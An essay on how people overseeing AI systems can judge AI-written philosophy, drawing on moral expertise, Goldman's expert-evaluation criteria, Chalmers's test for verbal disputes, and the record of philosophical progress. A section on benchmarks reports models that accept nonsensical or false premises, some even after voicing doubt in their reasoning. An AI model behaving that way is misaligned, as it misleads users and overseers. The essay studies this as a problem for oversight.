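A good judge of arguments could fill in the structure column without any view on charity, and would notice that the conclusion covers only one donation. People rarely come across a drowning child, but a donor can always save another child, so the conclusion that readers should give away most of their income needs a further premise about repeated sacrifices. The judge would also dismiss the objection that most people don't donate, because the argument is about what they ought to do.

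Knowledge of ethics becomes necessary at step 3, where the grader must judge whether it matters that the child is far away or that millions of other people could help. An ethicist knows the main proposals and the standard replies to them, but the grader still has to decide whether distance counts, and logic won't settle that.

Singer describes much of his work as showing people that their beliefs don't fit together, which leaves them to choose which one to give up. Here, his readers can avoid the conclusion by saying that it isn't wrong to leave the child in the pond. A grader has to do ethics even to confirm that the beliefs clash, because they clash only if there is no important difference between the cases, which brings the grader back to step 3.

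A story from Singer's lecture shows how far people can agree about structure. An ethics class at a community college in Missouri read Singer's essay with a reply by the philosopher John Arthur. Arthur pointed out that people could also help others by giving up a kidney or an eye, but he thought they clearly aren't obliged to do so whenever it would produce slightly more good. One student objected that people need both kidneys to live. Another, Chris Croy, knew this was false and began to think that giving up a kidney was a small sacrifice. He later gave one to a stranger, which started a chain through which four people received kidneys.

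Croy and Arthur could have agreed completely about what follows from Singer's principle, but Arthur was more confident that people may keep their organs, while Croy, in his own words, "bit the utilitarian bullet". Someone with medical knowledge can correct the first student, and a logician can check the inference, but neither can tell whether Arthur had refuted Singer or had unintentionally identified another good thing to do.

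### Finding an expert without being one

If an overseer needs ethical expertise, a company has to find people who have it. Cholbi (2007), in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*, argues that non-experts can't do this because they lack the knowledge to recognise moral experts, and that moral experts don't need to look for others.

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, explains why other fields escape this problem. Most people can't follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash. Outsiders can't check particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and outsiders can see that reactors work. A "cognitive island" is a field with no test that outsiders can use and no link to another field that has one. Nguyen thinks morality is a likely example and philosophy may be another.

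He allows that advice can be useful on an island, because a person with fairly good moral judgement can probably find a good adviser. But a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who makes him worse, even if no one is lazy or dishonest. The risk is especially high for an overseer who rates training examples, because small flaws in the ratings can compound, as on Adelstein's ladder.

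This can be hard to notice in one's own judgments. A reader of Forethought's post on AI and philosophy reported spending a month getting tarot readings from an AI and finding them considerably better than the reader's own, with deeper interpretations and a better eye for patterns. The AI's readings may well have been better in these ways, since people can judge depth and coherence, but a tarot reading can have plenty of both without being true.

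People might feel uneasy deferring even to a proven moral expert. They defer to a mechanic about an engine but find it odd to defer to anyone about right and wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains this as people's ordinary suspicion of deferring to an equal. If so, the unease should fade once an adviser is clearly better than they are, but people on an island have no easy way to tell whether one is.

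### When the expert is an AI

Goldman is more hopeful about novices. He lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records. He was writing about human experts, and the list needs some revision for AI.

Evidence of bias also works well for judging AIs. Goldman cites a 1999 study which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Anyone can ask similar questions about an AI, such as who trained it, what the training rewarded and who profits from its conclusion. Readers should be suspicious of an argument from a company's model that the company owes its models nothing. Evidence of bias helps less in choosing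 between two models if their developers trained both to please users.

Arguments can help a novice in two ways. The novice can follow an argument and check its steps, which Goldman calls direct justification, or infer from how an expert argues that she knows more than her rival, for instance because she answers every objection and the rival answers none. This indirect evidence is much weaker with AI, since a language model can produce some reply to any objection in seconds. Goldman already distrusted quick, smooth answers from people, because well-coached witnesses give them too. Direct checking gets easier with AI, because an overseer can make it define every term and explain every step for hours, which few human experts would tolerate.

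**Agreement** loses most of its value. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Suppose an expert X is twice as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X accepts it then doubles the odds that it is true. If a second expert, Y, accepts it as well, the odds change by the further factor

P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the claim is true) / P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the claim is false).

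If Y copies X, both probabilities are 1 and Y adds nothing. Starting from even odds, ten independent experts of this quality would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, while one expert and nine copies would leave them at 2 to 1. Y also adds nothing if it follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not the claim is true. So occasional disagreement between AI systems doesn't show that they are independent. Different companies' models share many sources, as do Adelstein's separate lines of AI philosophers, so an overseer should give the models' agreement much less weight than agreement among independent witnesses.

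Relying on credentials means relying on the judgment of whoever awards them. Goldman notes that a degree ultimately rests on agreement with the people who award it, because examiners pass students who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. For an AI, test scores and expert ratings serve as credentials, and they are only as good as the people who set the tests and gave the ratings. An exam may also be weaker evidence about a model than about a student, since the model may have seen the questions and answers in training.

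Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because even a novice can check whether a predicted eclipse happened. In principle, this works better for AI than for people, because an overseer can give a model thousands of questions with known answers, whereas a juror can't research an expert witness's past.

As Carlsmith noted, though, ethics offers no such feedback. A model's record in mathematics or programming is evidence about its ethics only if the same abilities produce both. A commenter at Forethought suggested also checking whether the basic norms of reasoning that an AI follows seem plausible in themselves. The overseer would need good views about reasoning to do this, though perhaps not about ethics.

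### Does philosophy have its own method?

Dai and Williamson disagree about whether a good record in science should count in philosophy. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, Williamson regards philosophy as one more science and holds that its progress comes from small contributions by thousands of researchers and doesn't depend on a few visionaries. On this view, theoretical physics might be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. The post infers that AI systems able to automate the sciences could also automate philosophy, with many copies working on separate parts of a problem. An overseer could then check one modest contribution at a time, and a model's success in mathematics would count in its favour.

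However, Williamson's view supports hiring generalists less than it first seems to. Kidney specialists referee research on kidneys, and in no science are the referees people who are simply good at judging theories. If ethics is one more specialised science, ethicists should judge it. Nguyen reports the philosopher Elijah Millgram's similar observation that university deans can't assess job candidates outside their own field and have to rely on the department.

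Dai, by contrast, doesn't think philosophers' methods are much like those of science. This view fits better with the idea that judging philosophy is a general skill, which someone might carry from metaphysics to ethics. But it also makes people with the skill harder to find, because success outside philosophy would be poor evidence of it.

Dai's main evidence is that mathematics and science have formal theories of how they work. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. Dai admits that these theories are far from perfect but says philosophy has nothing remotely like them, and asks why that is if philosophy is just another science.

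That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show that judging philosophy needs a special talent. Scientists had been judging each other's work competently for centuries before Ray Solomonoff published his theory in the 1960s. They had experiments to correct them, and the lack of anything similar in ethics seems a bigger difference than the lack of a formal theory. One commenter on the post made roughly this point, saying that philosophy is distinctive because people so easily get stuck in wrong answers. The post leans towards Dai's view, without much confidence.

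### What would show that the skills are separate

Neuropsychologists use double dissociations to decide whether two abilities are distinct. For example, some brain injuries leave people able to understand speech but barely able to produce it, while others leave people speaking fluently but understanding little. If only one of these patterns existed, it might be because one task is harder than the other and fails first. That explanation is much less plausible when both patterns occur.

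For overseers, a double dissociation would require two kinds of people. Some would judge ethical arguments well but be weak at ethics, such as a logician who reliably finds the missing premise in essays on euthanasia but knows little of the debate and handles real cases crudely. Others would be good at ethics but judge arguments poorly, such as an ethicist who knows the literature and gives sensible advice but overrates any essay whose conclusion she shares. The judging test would have to use ethical arguments, because a person can obviously judge arguments about time travel without knowing ethics.

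A few people who score high on judging progress and low on ethics, or the reverse, wouldn't be enough to show that the two skills are separate. Suppose both tests measure the same skill, and each has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that people's scores on two versions of it correlate at 0.7. If scores follow a bell curve, about 5 people in 1,000 will still land in the top quarter on judging and the bottom quarter on ethics by chance, and another 5 will do the reverse. If the two skills are unrelated, each group will contain about 62 people in 1,000. Researchers would therefore need to retest these people with new questions, since most of those who got their scores by chance wouldn't repeat the pattern.

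The ethics test is harder to write. It could ask about Goldman's secondary questions, such as what the main objections to a theory are and how its defenders reply, because people can look up the answers. Such a test could show that skill at judging ethical arguments is separate from knowing the field. To show that this skill is also separate from being right about ethics, researchers would need an answer key to ethics itself, and on Cholbi's view whoever wrote it would already have to know the correct moral theory.

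## Recognising confused questions

An overseer can compare answers skilfully and still miss that the question has no answer. Suppose two AI systems try to work out what time it is at the North Pole. One argues for Greenwich time, and the other for the time in Norway, where many polar expeditions start. A careful grader could rank the two essays for clarity and evidence. But local time depends on longitude, and all lines of longitude meet at the pole, so the question has no correct answer until somebody picks a time zone. If the grader's only task is to choose the better essay, training will reward the system that argued better, even though neither answer is correct.

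Carlsmith thinks this kind of failure is common in philosophy. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Utopia on earth and morality without guilt* (2021), he suggested that philosophers go wrong more often by being confused about the fundamentals of the discussion than by picking the wrong view. The host, Spencer Greenberg, had come to regard "What is beauty?" and "What does it mean to really know something?" as non-questions, which stop being interesting once someone separates their possible meanings. Carlsmith agreed that many philosophical questions are probably confused, but said philosophy had also helped him with real ones, such as whether consciousness could be non-physical.

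The ability to spot confused questions may often be knowledge of the subject. Anyone who knows how longitude works, for example, will see the problem with the polar question at once. Philosophers have nonetheless proposed procedures for spotting them that are supposed to work on any subject.

### Four procedures

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle called one kind of confusion a category mistake. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he imagines a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects one more building, but the university is how everything he has already seen is organised. Ryle thought philosophers made the same mistake about the mind when they looked for a hidden thing behind intelligent behaviour.

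His procedure, from an earlier paper, is to take a sentence with a gap and see what can fill it. "Socrates is in bed" makes sense and "Saturday is in bed" is absurd, so people and days belong to different categories. But the test produces too many categories. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart pointed out that "the seat of the ___ is hard" works for a chair but not for a table, though treating both as furniture causes no philosophical confusion. The test also relies on our sense of what is absurd, which isn't always reliable. Before Einstein, it would have sounded absurd to say that two events happen at the same time for one observer and at different times for another.

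The philosopher Rudolf Carnap asked instead which rules would settle a question. In a 1950 paper he distinguished questions inside a "framework", meaning a way of talking and its rules of evidence, from questions about the framework as a whole. "Is there a prime number between 24 and 30?" is internal to arithmetic, and anyone can check that the answer is 29. "Do numbers really exist?" is external if the person asking won't accept that answer as settling it. Carnap thought external questions made sense only as practical questions about whether to adopt a way of talking. The polar question fits his account, since people at the pole keep whatever time is convenient.

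External questions may not all be like this. The philosopher W. V. Quine denied a sharp line between choosing a language and stating facts, and someone who asks whether numbers exist may insist that they weren't asking which language to use.

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers the most usable procedure. A dispute is verbal, in his sense, when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. To find out, he proposes three steps:

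1. Bar the suspect word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two people still disagree about, where the disagreement isn't itself verbal and is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the original dispute was verbal, with one exception that matters a good deal for AI.

Astronomers who dispute whether Pluto is a planet agree about its size, orbit and neighbours, so if they stop using the word "planet", it is hard to find anything left to argue about. In a dispute about free will, one philosopher holds that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, and another denies it. Without the phrase "free will", they might still disagree about whether such people deserve blame, or they might find that they agree about that too. Chalmers therefore says that no sentence is verbal in itself, because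 the same words can produce a real dispute between one pair of people and a merely verbal one between another.

The procedure can't find every confusion. Chalmers designed it to catch people talking past each other, but people who understand each other can still share a false belief. Two eighteenth-century chemists, for example, could have argued about whether phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, had negative weight. They could have gone on disagreeing whichever words they barred, because both falsely believed that phlogiston existed.

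In a series of blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky advised explaining why a confused question seems to arise. He suggested replacing "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?", which has an answer whether or not anyone is free. He wanted an account of the mental process that produces the puzzlement, and thought that proving the question meaningless wasn't enough if the puzzlement remained.

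In Yudkowsky's example, a factory worker sorts blue, egg-shaped, furry objects called bleggs from red, smooth cubes called rubes. The worker picks up a blue cube. Even after learning its colour, shape, texture and contents, the worker may feel that one more fact is missing, which is whether it is *really* a blegg. Yudkowsky attributes this feeling to the mind summarising all the features with a single label, which can feel unsettled even after every feature is known.

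A psychological explanation of why people find a question puzzling can show why a confused question persists, but it can't establish that the question is confused. A psychologist could presumably explain why people believe that 7 + 5 = 12, and that wouldn't cast doubt on the sum. The explanation counts against a question only if it also gives us reason to think that people would be just as puzzled if there were nothing to find out.

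### Does a model "really" have preferences?

Suppose a model can choose between writing poems and entering data, and nearly always chooses poems. Mira says it prefers poetry. Tom says it doesn't really have preferences and only writes the way people with preferences write. An overseer has to decide whether an AI-written essay on their dispute has any value.

The first step is to bar "preference", along with "want", "like", "desire" and "really", since any of these would bring the same problem back. Mira and Tom then try to say what they disagree about. They might consider these sentences:

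| Candidate sentence | What would bear on it |
|---|---|
| The model would choose the same way if someone reworded or reordered the options. | More trials |
| It would give up points in a game to avoid data entry. | More trials |
| The process that produces its choice also produces its explanation of the choice. | Research on the model's internals |
| There is something it is like for the model to be stuck with data entry. | Nobody knows how to test this |
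| The company ought to spare it data entry for its own sake. | Moral argument |

Next they check whether any of these disagreements is part of the original one. By Chalmers's rough test, it is if both people would answer yes to the original question once they agreed that the sentence was true, and no once they agreed that it was false. Suppose more trials show that the model's choices are perfectly stable. Mira feels vindicated, but Tom replies that a thermostat is stable too. They still disagree about the original question, so that disagreement isn't about stability.

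Mira and Tom agree that the model probably feels nothing. Tom would change his mind about its preferences if he thought it felt anything, but Mira says it has preferences anyway. She means a stable tendency that guides choices (preference₁), while he means a felt wanting (preference₂). If they also agree about how the company should treat the model, they disagree only about the word "preference". The overseer should then reject an essay that declares either of them right, however good its arguments are.

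They may disagree about how the company should treat the model. Mira might think that preference₁ alone gives it a reason to spare the model data entry, while Tom might think that only feelings matter morally. If that is what they meant, they had a moral dispute all along, and a useful essay would address that dispute.

A different pair of colleagues might agree that preferences require feeling and disagree about whether this model feels anything. If they bar the word "feel", they will turn to near-synonyms such as "experience" or "conscious", and once those are barred too, they won't be able to state their disagreement at all. Chalmers makes an exception here and doesn't call the disagreement verbal, because he thinks a few "bedrock" concepts, probably including consciousness and the moral "ought", are so basic that people can disagree about them without being able to put the disagreement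 in other terms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, by contrast, held that once we know everything about how a system functions, any further question about its consciousness is empty.

The test is very good at removing bad versions of the question about preferences, but it often leaves the overseer with questions about consciousness or ethics, where having no other words for a question doesn't show that it is empty. Overseers of AI philosophy most need help with these subjects.

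The word can also matter. If the company has promised in writing to respect its models' "preferences", somebody has to decide what the promise covers, just as courts have to decide what counts as murder. Chalmers accepts that disputes about words can be important for this reason. But this dispute is still about what the company should take the word to mean, and studying the model more closely won't settle it.

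An overseer usually has one essay and no second party, but Chalmers notes that the method also works on a single person's claims. The overseer can ask the AI to restate its thesis without the word "preference". A fluent model will always produce an answer, so the overseer still has to check that the original essay was arguing for the restated thesis.

### Dismissing a real question

Anyone who learns these procedures can overuse them. The standard example is the logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s that included Carnap. They held that a sentence is true or false only if definitions settle it or observation could count for or against it. "God is outside time" and "cruelty is wrong" meet neither condition. Positivists dismissed most of metaphysics as nonsense, and many of them shared Ayer's view that moral judgements only express attitudes. An overseer applying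 this rule in 1936 would have rejected every essay that claimed to establish what people owe each other.

The positivists' criterion, that a sentence is meaningful only if it is true by definition or testable by observation, fails its own test. It isn't true by definition, because people ordinarily call plenty of untestable sentences meaningful, and no observation could count against it. Some positivists answered that it was a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful". That makes it consistent, but people who study ethics can then decline the proposal, and it doesn't show whether their questions are real.

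The rule was also surprisingly hard to write down. In 1936 Ayer counted a statement as meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implied an observation that those premises didn't imply alone. He wanted to exclude sentences like "the Absolute is lazy". But that sentence and the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this page is white" together imply that the page is white, which the premise doesn't imply alone. The sentence therefore counts as meaningful, and so does any other by the same argument. Ayer saw the problem and tightened the rule in 1946. Three years later the logician Alonzo Church proved that, for any statement, the new version still counted either it or its negation as meaningful.

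Accepting a confused question wastes effort and may put a made-up answer into an AI's training. Wrongly dismissing a real question can do more harm, because people stop working on it. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right thing to do is declare it over. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that calling a philosophical dispute merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers tend to choose their words carefully. I expect careful people to talk past each other less often than most, though Chalmers thinks verbal disputes affect nearly all of philosophy's "What is X?" debates.

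### Measuring people

Psychologists have studied a much cruder kind of nonsense. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) took sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" from two websites that string buzzwords together at random. They asked people to rate each sentence from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound").

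In the first of four studies, 279 Canadian undergraduates rated ten such sentences 2.6 on average. About 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3 ("fairly profound"), and only 18% gave one below 2. Students who gave higher ratings did worse on a vocabulary test (a correlation of −0.37) and on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer (−0.33). A second study, with 187 American adults, found similar relationships.

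The researchers also used a questionnaire closer to Ryle's idea of a category mistake, which asked whether sentences such as "A rock lives for a long time" could be literally true. People who said yes more often also found the random sentences more profound, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 in the two studies. This suggests that people who tend to mix up categories also tend to be impressed by nonsense. But noticing that rocks aren't alive is much easier than noticing a category mistake in a theory of the mind.

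People might also give high ratings because they are credulous about everything. To check, Pennycook and colleagues added motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain" in two further studies. People rated these higher than the random sentences, by 3.05 to 2.72 in one study and 3.13 to 2.29 in the other. But people who rated one kind highly tended to rate the other highly too, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.43. Some also found depth in "Most people enjoy some sort of music". The researchers accepted that they had partly measured something like general gullibility, and *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* makes the same point.

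A better measure of discernment is how much higher someone rates the quotations than the random sentences. This gap correlated only weakly with reasoning ability, at 0.23 in the third study and a statistically insignificant 0.10 in the fourth. Among people in the fourth study who didn't say they knew of Deepak Chopra, the author whose tweets supplied many of the buzzwords, the correlation was 0.19. So there is much weaker evidence that good reasoners *distinguish* depth from nonsense than that they rate nonsense low.

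*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) provides some evidence against the credulity explanation. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues asked people to judge true and false statements about politics and COVID-19 vaccines, and measured their ability to tell true from false separately from their general readiness to say "true". They expected people who liked pseudo-profound sentences to be readier to say "true". Instead, these people were worse at telling true from false, and liking such sentences had no robust link with readiness to say "true". Earlier research had found the opposite, so the question is still open.

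In *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, the physician Craig Dalton (2016) objected that a random sentence can still mean something to a reader. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for over a decade, and she found it interesting even after learning that a computer had written it. He explained that in Buddhism "phenomena" can mean the passing thoughts that distract the mind, and that contemplating wholeness may quiet them.

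In *It's still bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) replied that they define bullshit by how it is produced, so a reader finding meaning in it doesn't change what it is. They also reanalysed the five random sentences that people had rated most profound. If these had hidden meaning, better reasoners might have appreciated them more, but ratings of these sentences correlated more negatively with reasoning scores (−0.36) than ratings of the five least profound did (−0.23).

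That is a reasonable defence of the study, but the definition is little help to an overseer. Researchers know that these sentences, like hoax papers, are empty because they know how the text was produced. An overseer knows that a language model wrote the essay, but still has to work out whether it makes sense.

### How often models object

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) tested models on the same sort of sentences. People rated the pseudo-profound statements 2.56 on average, below the midpoint of 3, while the models of the time generally failed to rate them below the midpoint. Tk-Instruct was an exception, but it also underrated the motivational quotations, so its low ratings are not evidence that it could recognise nonsense.

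More recent tests ask models questions that rest on a mistake and record whether the models object. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and phrased each at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true. With reasoning switched on, models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims, rising to between 37% and 70% when the user demanded an article.

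Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points and made the models more decisive, including when they were wrong. The researchers examined 240 responses in which two models supported false claims, and found that the model had expressed doubt somewhere in its reasoning in 57% of them. *AbstentionBench*, which tested 20 models on questions that they should decline to answer for various reasons, found that training models to reason made them 24% less likely to abstain on average.

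BullshitBench, a public test by a developer known as petergpt, is closer to the present subject because its questions are nonsensical. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time. Other models were slower to improve. In results that petergpt published in *BullshitBench v2* in May 2026, the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34 of 100 nonsensical questions, partly challenged 39, and accepted the other 27.

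Three AI judges sort the responses into these categories, as Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark* explains. Their job is fairly easy, because the test's author has already decided that the question is nonsense and they only have to check whether the model objected. A blog post, *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, criticises the charts for calling this "detection". A model might notice that a term is made up, say so, and then build an answer around it anyway. The benchmark counts that as a failure, even though the model noticed the problem. An overseer would want to know whether a failing model had noticed, since a model that can't recognise nonsense needs different training from one that recognises it and answers anyway.

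These figures also leave out the opposite error, in which a model rejects a true assumption. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested methods that make models check a question's assumptions before answering. The methods that did better on questions with false assumptions tended to do worse on normal ones, because their weak fact-checking also rejected true assumptions. Benchmarks can hide this problem by including a far higher share of questions with false assumptions than people really ask.

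Suppose a model objects to 90% of confused questions and wrongly objects to 20% of good ones. On a test where half the questions are confused, it responds correctly 85% of the time, while a model that never objects does so 50% of the time. If only 5% of the questions people ask in practice are confused, the first model is right about 80% of the time and the second 95%. Nobody knows what share of philosophical questions are confused. Carlsmith's view suggests that many are, while the warning about the burden of proof suggests that an overseer shouldn't assume so.

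Most of these tests concern facts that someone can look up, but *XYBench* (2026) points out that people also make mistaken assumptions about how to divide up a problem or which method will solve it. These mistakes matter more for philosophy, and fact-checking won't catch them. The benchmark tests whether models notice them in requests for help, where the person has a goal that a better method would reach. A philosopher asking what knowledge is may have no such goal to check against.

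Whoever wrote each of these tests knows where the nonsense is, but philosophical confusion is usually accidental. Intelligent people can miss it for generations, and it is phrased in words that make sense in other contexts. Even when someone identifies it, others may reasonably disagree. Suppose a benchmark described everything about how a mouse's brain functions and then asked whether the mouse is conscious. Dennett would mark "the question is empty" as correct, and Chalmers would mark it as wrong.

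## What the record of philosophy shows about recognising progress

Philosophers judged each other's arguments for more than two thousand years before AI systems produced any. If some of them could recognise progress, the record should include advances that people noticed at the time and most of the field later accepted. Surveys are the easiest part of this record to read, but they mostly report which positions philosophers hold, which is only indirect evidence of how well they judge arguments.

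### What philosophers believe

In late 2009, Bourget and Chalmers sent a survey with 30 multiple-choice questions to all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments, and 931 (47%) completed it. They report the results in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013). The departments leaned heavily towards analytic philosophy, the style that dominates English-speaking universities.

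In 2020 the two philosophers ran a larger survey with 100 questions, which 1,785 of 7,685 people (23%) completed. They measured change by comparing the 2009 answers with those of 648 people in 100 similar departments, where the response rate was 27%. The table gives the most popular answer in 2009 to each of six central questions and the share of people who accepted it or leaned towards it.

| Question | Leading answer in 2009 | 2009 | 2020 |
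|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world? | Yes, and we can know about it | 82% | 83% |
| Is there a god? | No | 73% | 74% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if earlier causes determine what we do | 59% | 63% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 57% | 57% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes | 56% | 60% |
| Which theory of right action is correct? | Deontology, which is based on duties | 26% | 23% |

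Only the first two answers come close to a consensus, and support for them changed little in eleven years. The largest gain, on free will, was just under four points, and differences in who replied could easily explain a change of that size. At that rate, the leading view would need about another 80 years to reach 90%. Among people who took both surveys, support for most views shifted by less than two points, but this is a net figure, and more people may have switched in opposite directions.

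If specialists knew the answers, they might agree with each other more than other philosophers do. The 2009 survey allows a rough test, using the eight two-answer questions on which specialists and non-specialists differed by more than the survey's average of about 9 points. Among people who chose one of the two answers, specialists agreed with each other more than non-specialists did on four of these questions and less on the other four. For example, 70% of decision theorists favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, compared with 59% of other philosophers. But philosophers of science split 54 to 46 over whether laws of nature are anything more than regularities, while other philosophers split 72 to 28.

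The largest gap by far was over religion, where 87% of non-specialists supported atheism, compared with 21% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. Believers are probably more likely to choose the subject, so the gap doesn't show that specialists have found a proof that God exists. Bourget and Chalmers can't tell from the survey whether specialising changes people's views or their views lead them to specialise.

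Specialists were also somewhat more likely than non-specialists to reject the choice on offer (15% of the time, against 12%), for instance by accepting both answers or calling the question too unclear. When specialists were asked to choose between empiricism and rationalism, the views that knowledge comes mainly from experience or mainly from reason, 39% rejected the choice. Specialists may be better at spotting badly formed questions, though they might also just dislike crude labels in a subject they know well.

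Philosophers were poor at predicting the results of Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers' views. An overseer should therefore be wary of an adviser, human or AI, who dismisses an argument because "most philosophers" reject its conclusion.

### Three measures of progress

Whether figures like these are bad news depends on how one measures progress. Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, measures it by "collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions, and thinks philosophy does badly by that standard compared with mathematics and the natural sciences over the same period. When he wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 open problems David Hilbert listed in 1900, and partly solved seven more. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). *Are Philosophers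 Absurd?* (2026) reports the same lack of convergence despite long-term growth in professional philosophers' output.

Chalmers blames the low convergence partly on how easy it is to deny a premise. Mathematicians start from axioms that hardly anyone disputes, and scientists from observations that others can repeat. A philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject one of the premises without much consequence, so opponents end up with more sophisticated versions of the views they started with.

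His measure deliberately leaves out a lot. He accepts that philosophers have developed better arguments, discovered new positions and learned how views are connected. He also thinks they have converged on many smaller claims, especially negative ones. When he informally asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone considers successful, most suggestions were refutations of fairly specific views.

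Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, asks more bluntly whether philosophers have ever solved a philosophical problem. He doesn't require them to convert their opponents, because scientists rarely do that either, but in science the next generation accepts the better theory. Dietrich imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, where he faints in a physics lecture on learning that heavy things don't fall faster, but is soon correcting the professor in a metaphysics class.

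Dietrich anticipates the objection that philosophers now know slavery is wrong. He answers that activists and politicians led that change, and that philosophers still can't agree on *why* slavery is wrong, which is what they are supposed to explain. This standard is very demanding because it gives no credit for ruling out bad explanations. His story about Aristotle also depends on which class Aristotle attends. Aristotle founded logic as a subject, yet a modern logic course would baffle him. Dietrich dismisses this by calling modern logic a "patina" on an unchanged subject, but it is hard to see why it doesn't count as an advance.

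Few philosophers share his view. In the 2020 survey, 42% said there had been a lot of philosophical progress, 47% a little and 4% none.

In 2017 the philosopher Daniel Stoljar defended what he calls reasonable optimism, which judges progress by whether philosophers have answered a reasonable number of the big questions of the past. He separates topics, which last for centuries, from the particular questions people ask about them. Someone who looks only at the topics will miss the progress made on those questions. The relation between mind and body is one such topic. In 1637 Descartes asked whether a machine could ever reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, and he thought not. We now know he was wrong, but people still argue about whether such a machine could be conscious.

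Stoljar's distinction is useful, but it makes optimism easier to defend, because a narrow enough version of any long-standing question has probably been answered. He and Chalmers could agree about nearly every episode in the history of philosophy and still judge that history differently. None of the three measures directly tests the skill an overseer needs, which is recognising that new work is an advance before everyone else agrees that it is.

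### What contemporaries noticed

In June 1963 the journal *Analysis* published Gettier's three-page attack on the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. By December Michael Clark had replied in the same journal, accepting Gettier's counterexamples and proposing a fourth condition for knowledge, that a person's grounds must all be true. In 1964 John Turk Saunders and Narayan Champawat published counterexamples to Clark. Within about eighteen months, philosophers had recognised the problem, suggested a repair and found fault with the repair.

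Philosophers were slower to recognise the importance of such cases before Gettier explained that they challenged the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Russell had published a similar case in 1948, in which a man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, but it received much less attention.

Chalmers cites Gettier's argument against defining knowledge as justified true belief as a rare argument that nearly all philosophers accept. Yet in the 2020 survey, 24% of those who answered a question about the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned towards that definition. Among people who chose one of the main answers, the figure was 20% for specialists in the theory of knowledge and 30% for everyone else. Some who favoured the definition may have had a reply to Gettier, and others may have misremembered the debate. Even so, "nearly all" overstates the agreement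 on what may be philosophy's clearest success.

Gottlob Frege's logic had a much worse reception. His *Begriffsschrift* (1879) introduced a way to express how words like "every" and "some" combine. It can distinguish "everyone loves someone" from "there is someone whom everyone loves", which traditional logic couldn't do systematically. Logicians now regard the book as the start of modern logic.

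The English logician John Venn reviewed Frege's *Begriffsschrift* in 1880 and thought its system couldn't compare with that of George Boole, who had turned logic into a kind of algebra. Venn later called Frege's system "cumbrous and inconvenient". In Germany, Ernst Schröder complained that Frege had ignored Boole. Schröder saw that Frege could express generality precisely, but thought a small change to Boole's notation would do the same. The French historian of mathematics Paul Tannery found the explanations inadequate and the notation too complex. Russell gave the first extended account of Frege's work in English in 1903, 24 years after the book appeared. By then he had also found a contradiction in Frege's later system.

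Venn and Schröder missed the advance even though they were among the best-qualified judges alive. Their expertise may have got in the way, because they measured the book against the system they already knew. Its notation, which ran down the page in branching diagrams, also made the advance harder to recognise. When the American philosopher Charles Peirce published a similar idea in the 1880s in a more familiar algebraic style, Schröder adopted it. An overseer could likewise miss the value of an AI's argument that is original but awkwardly presented.

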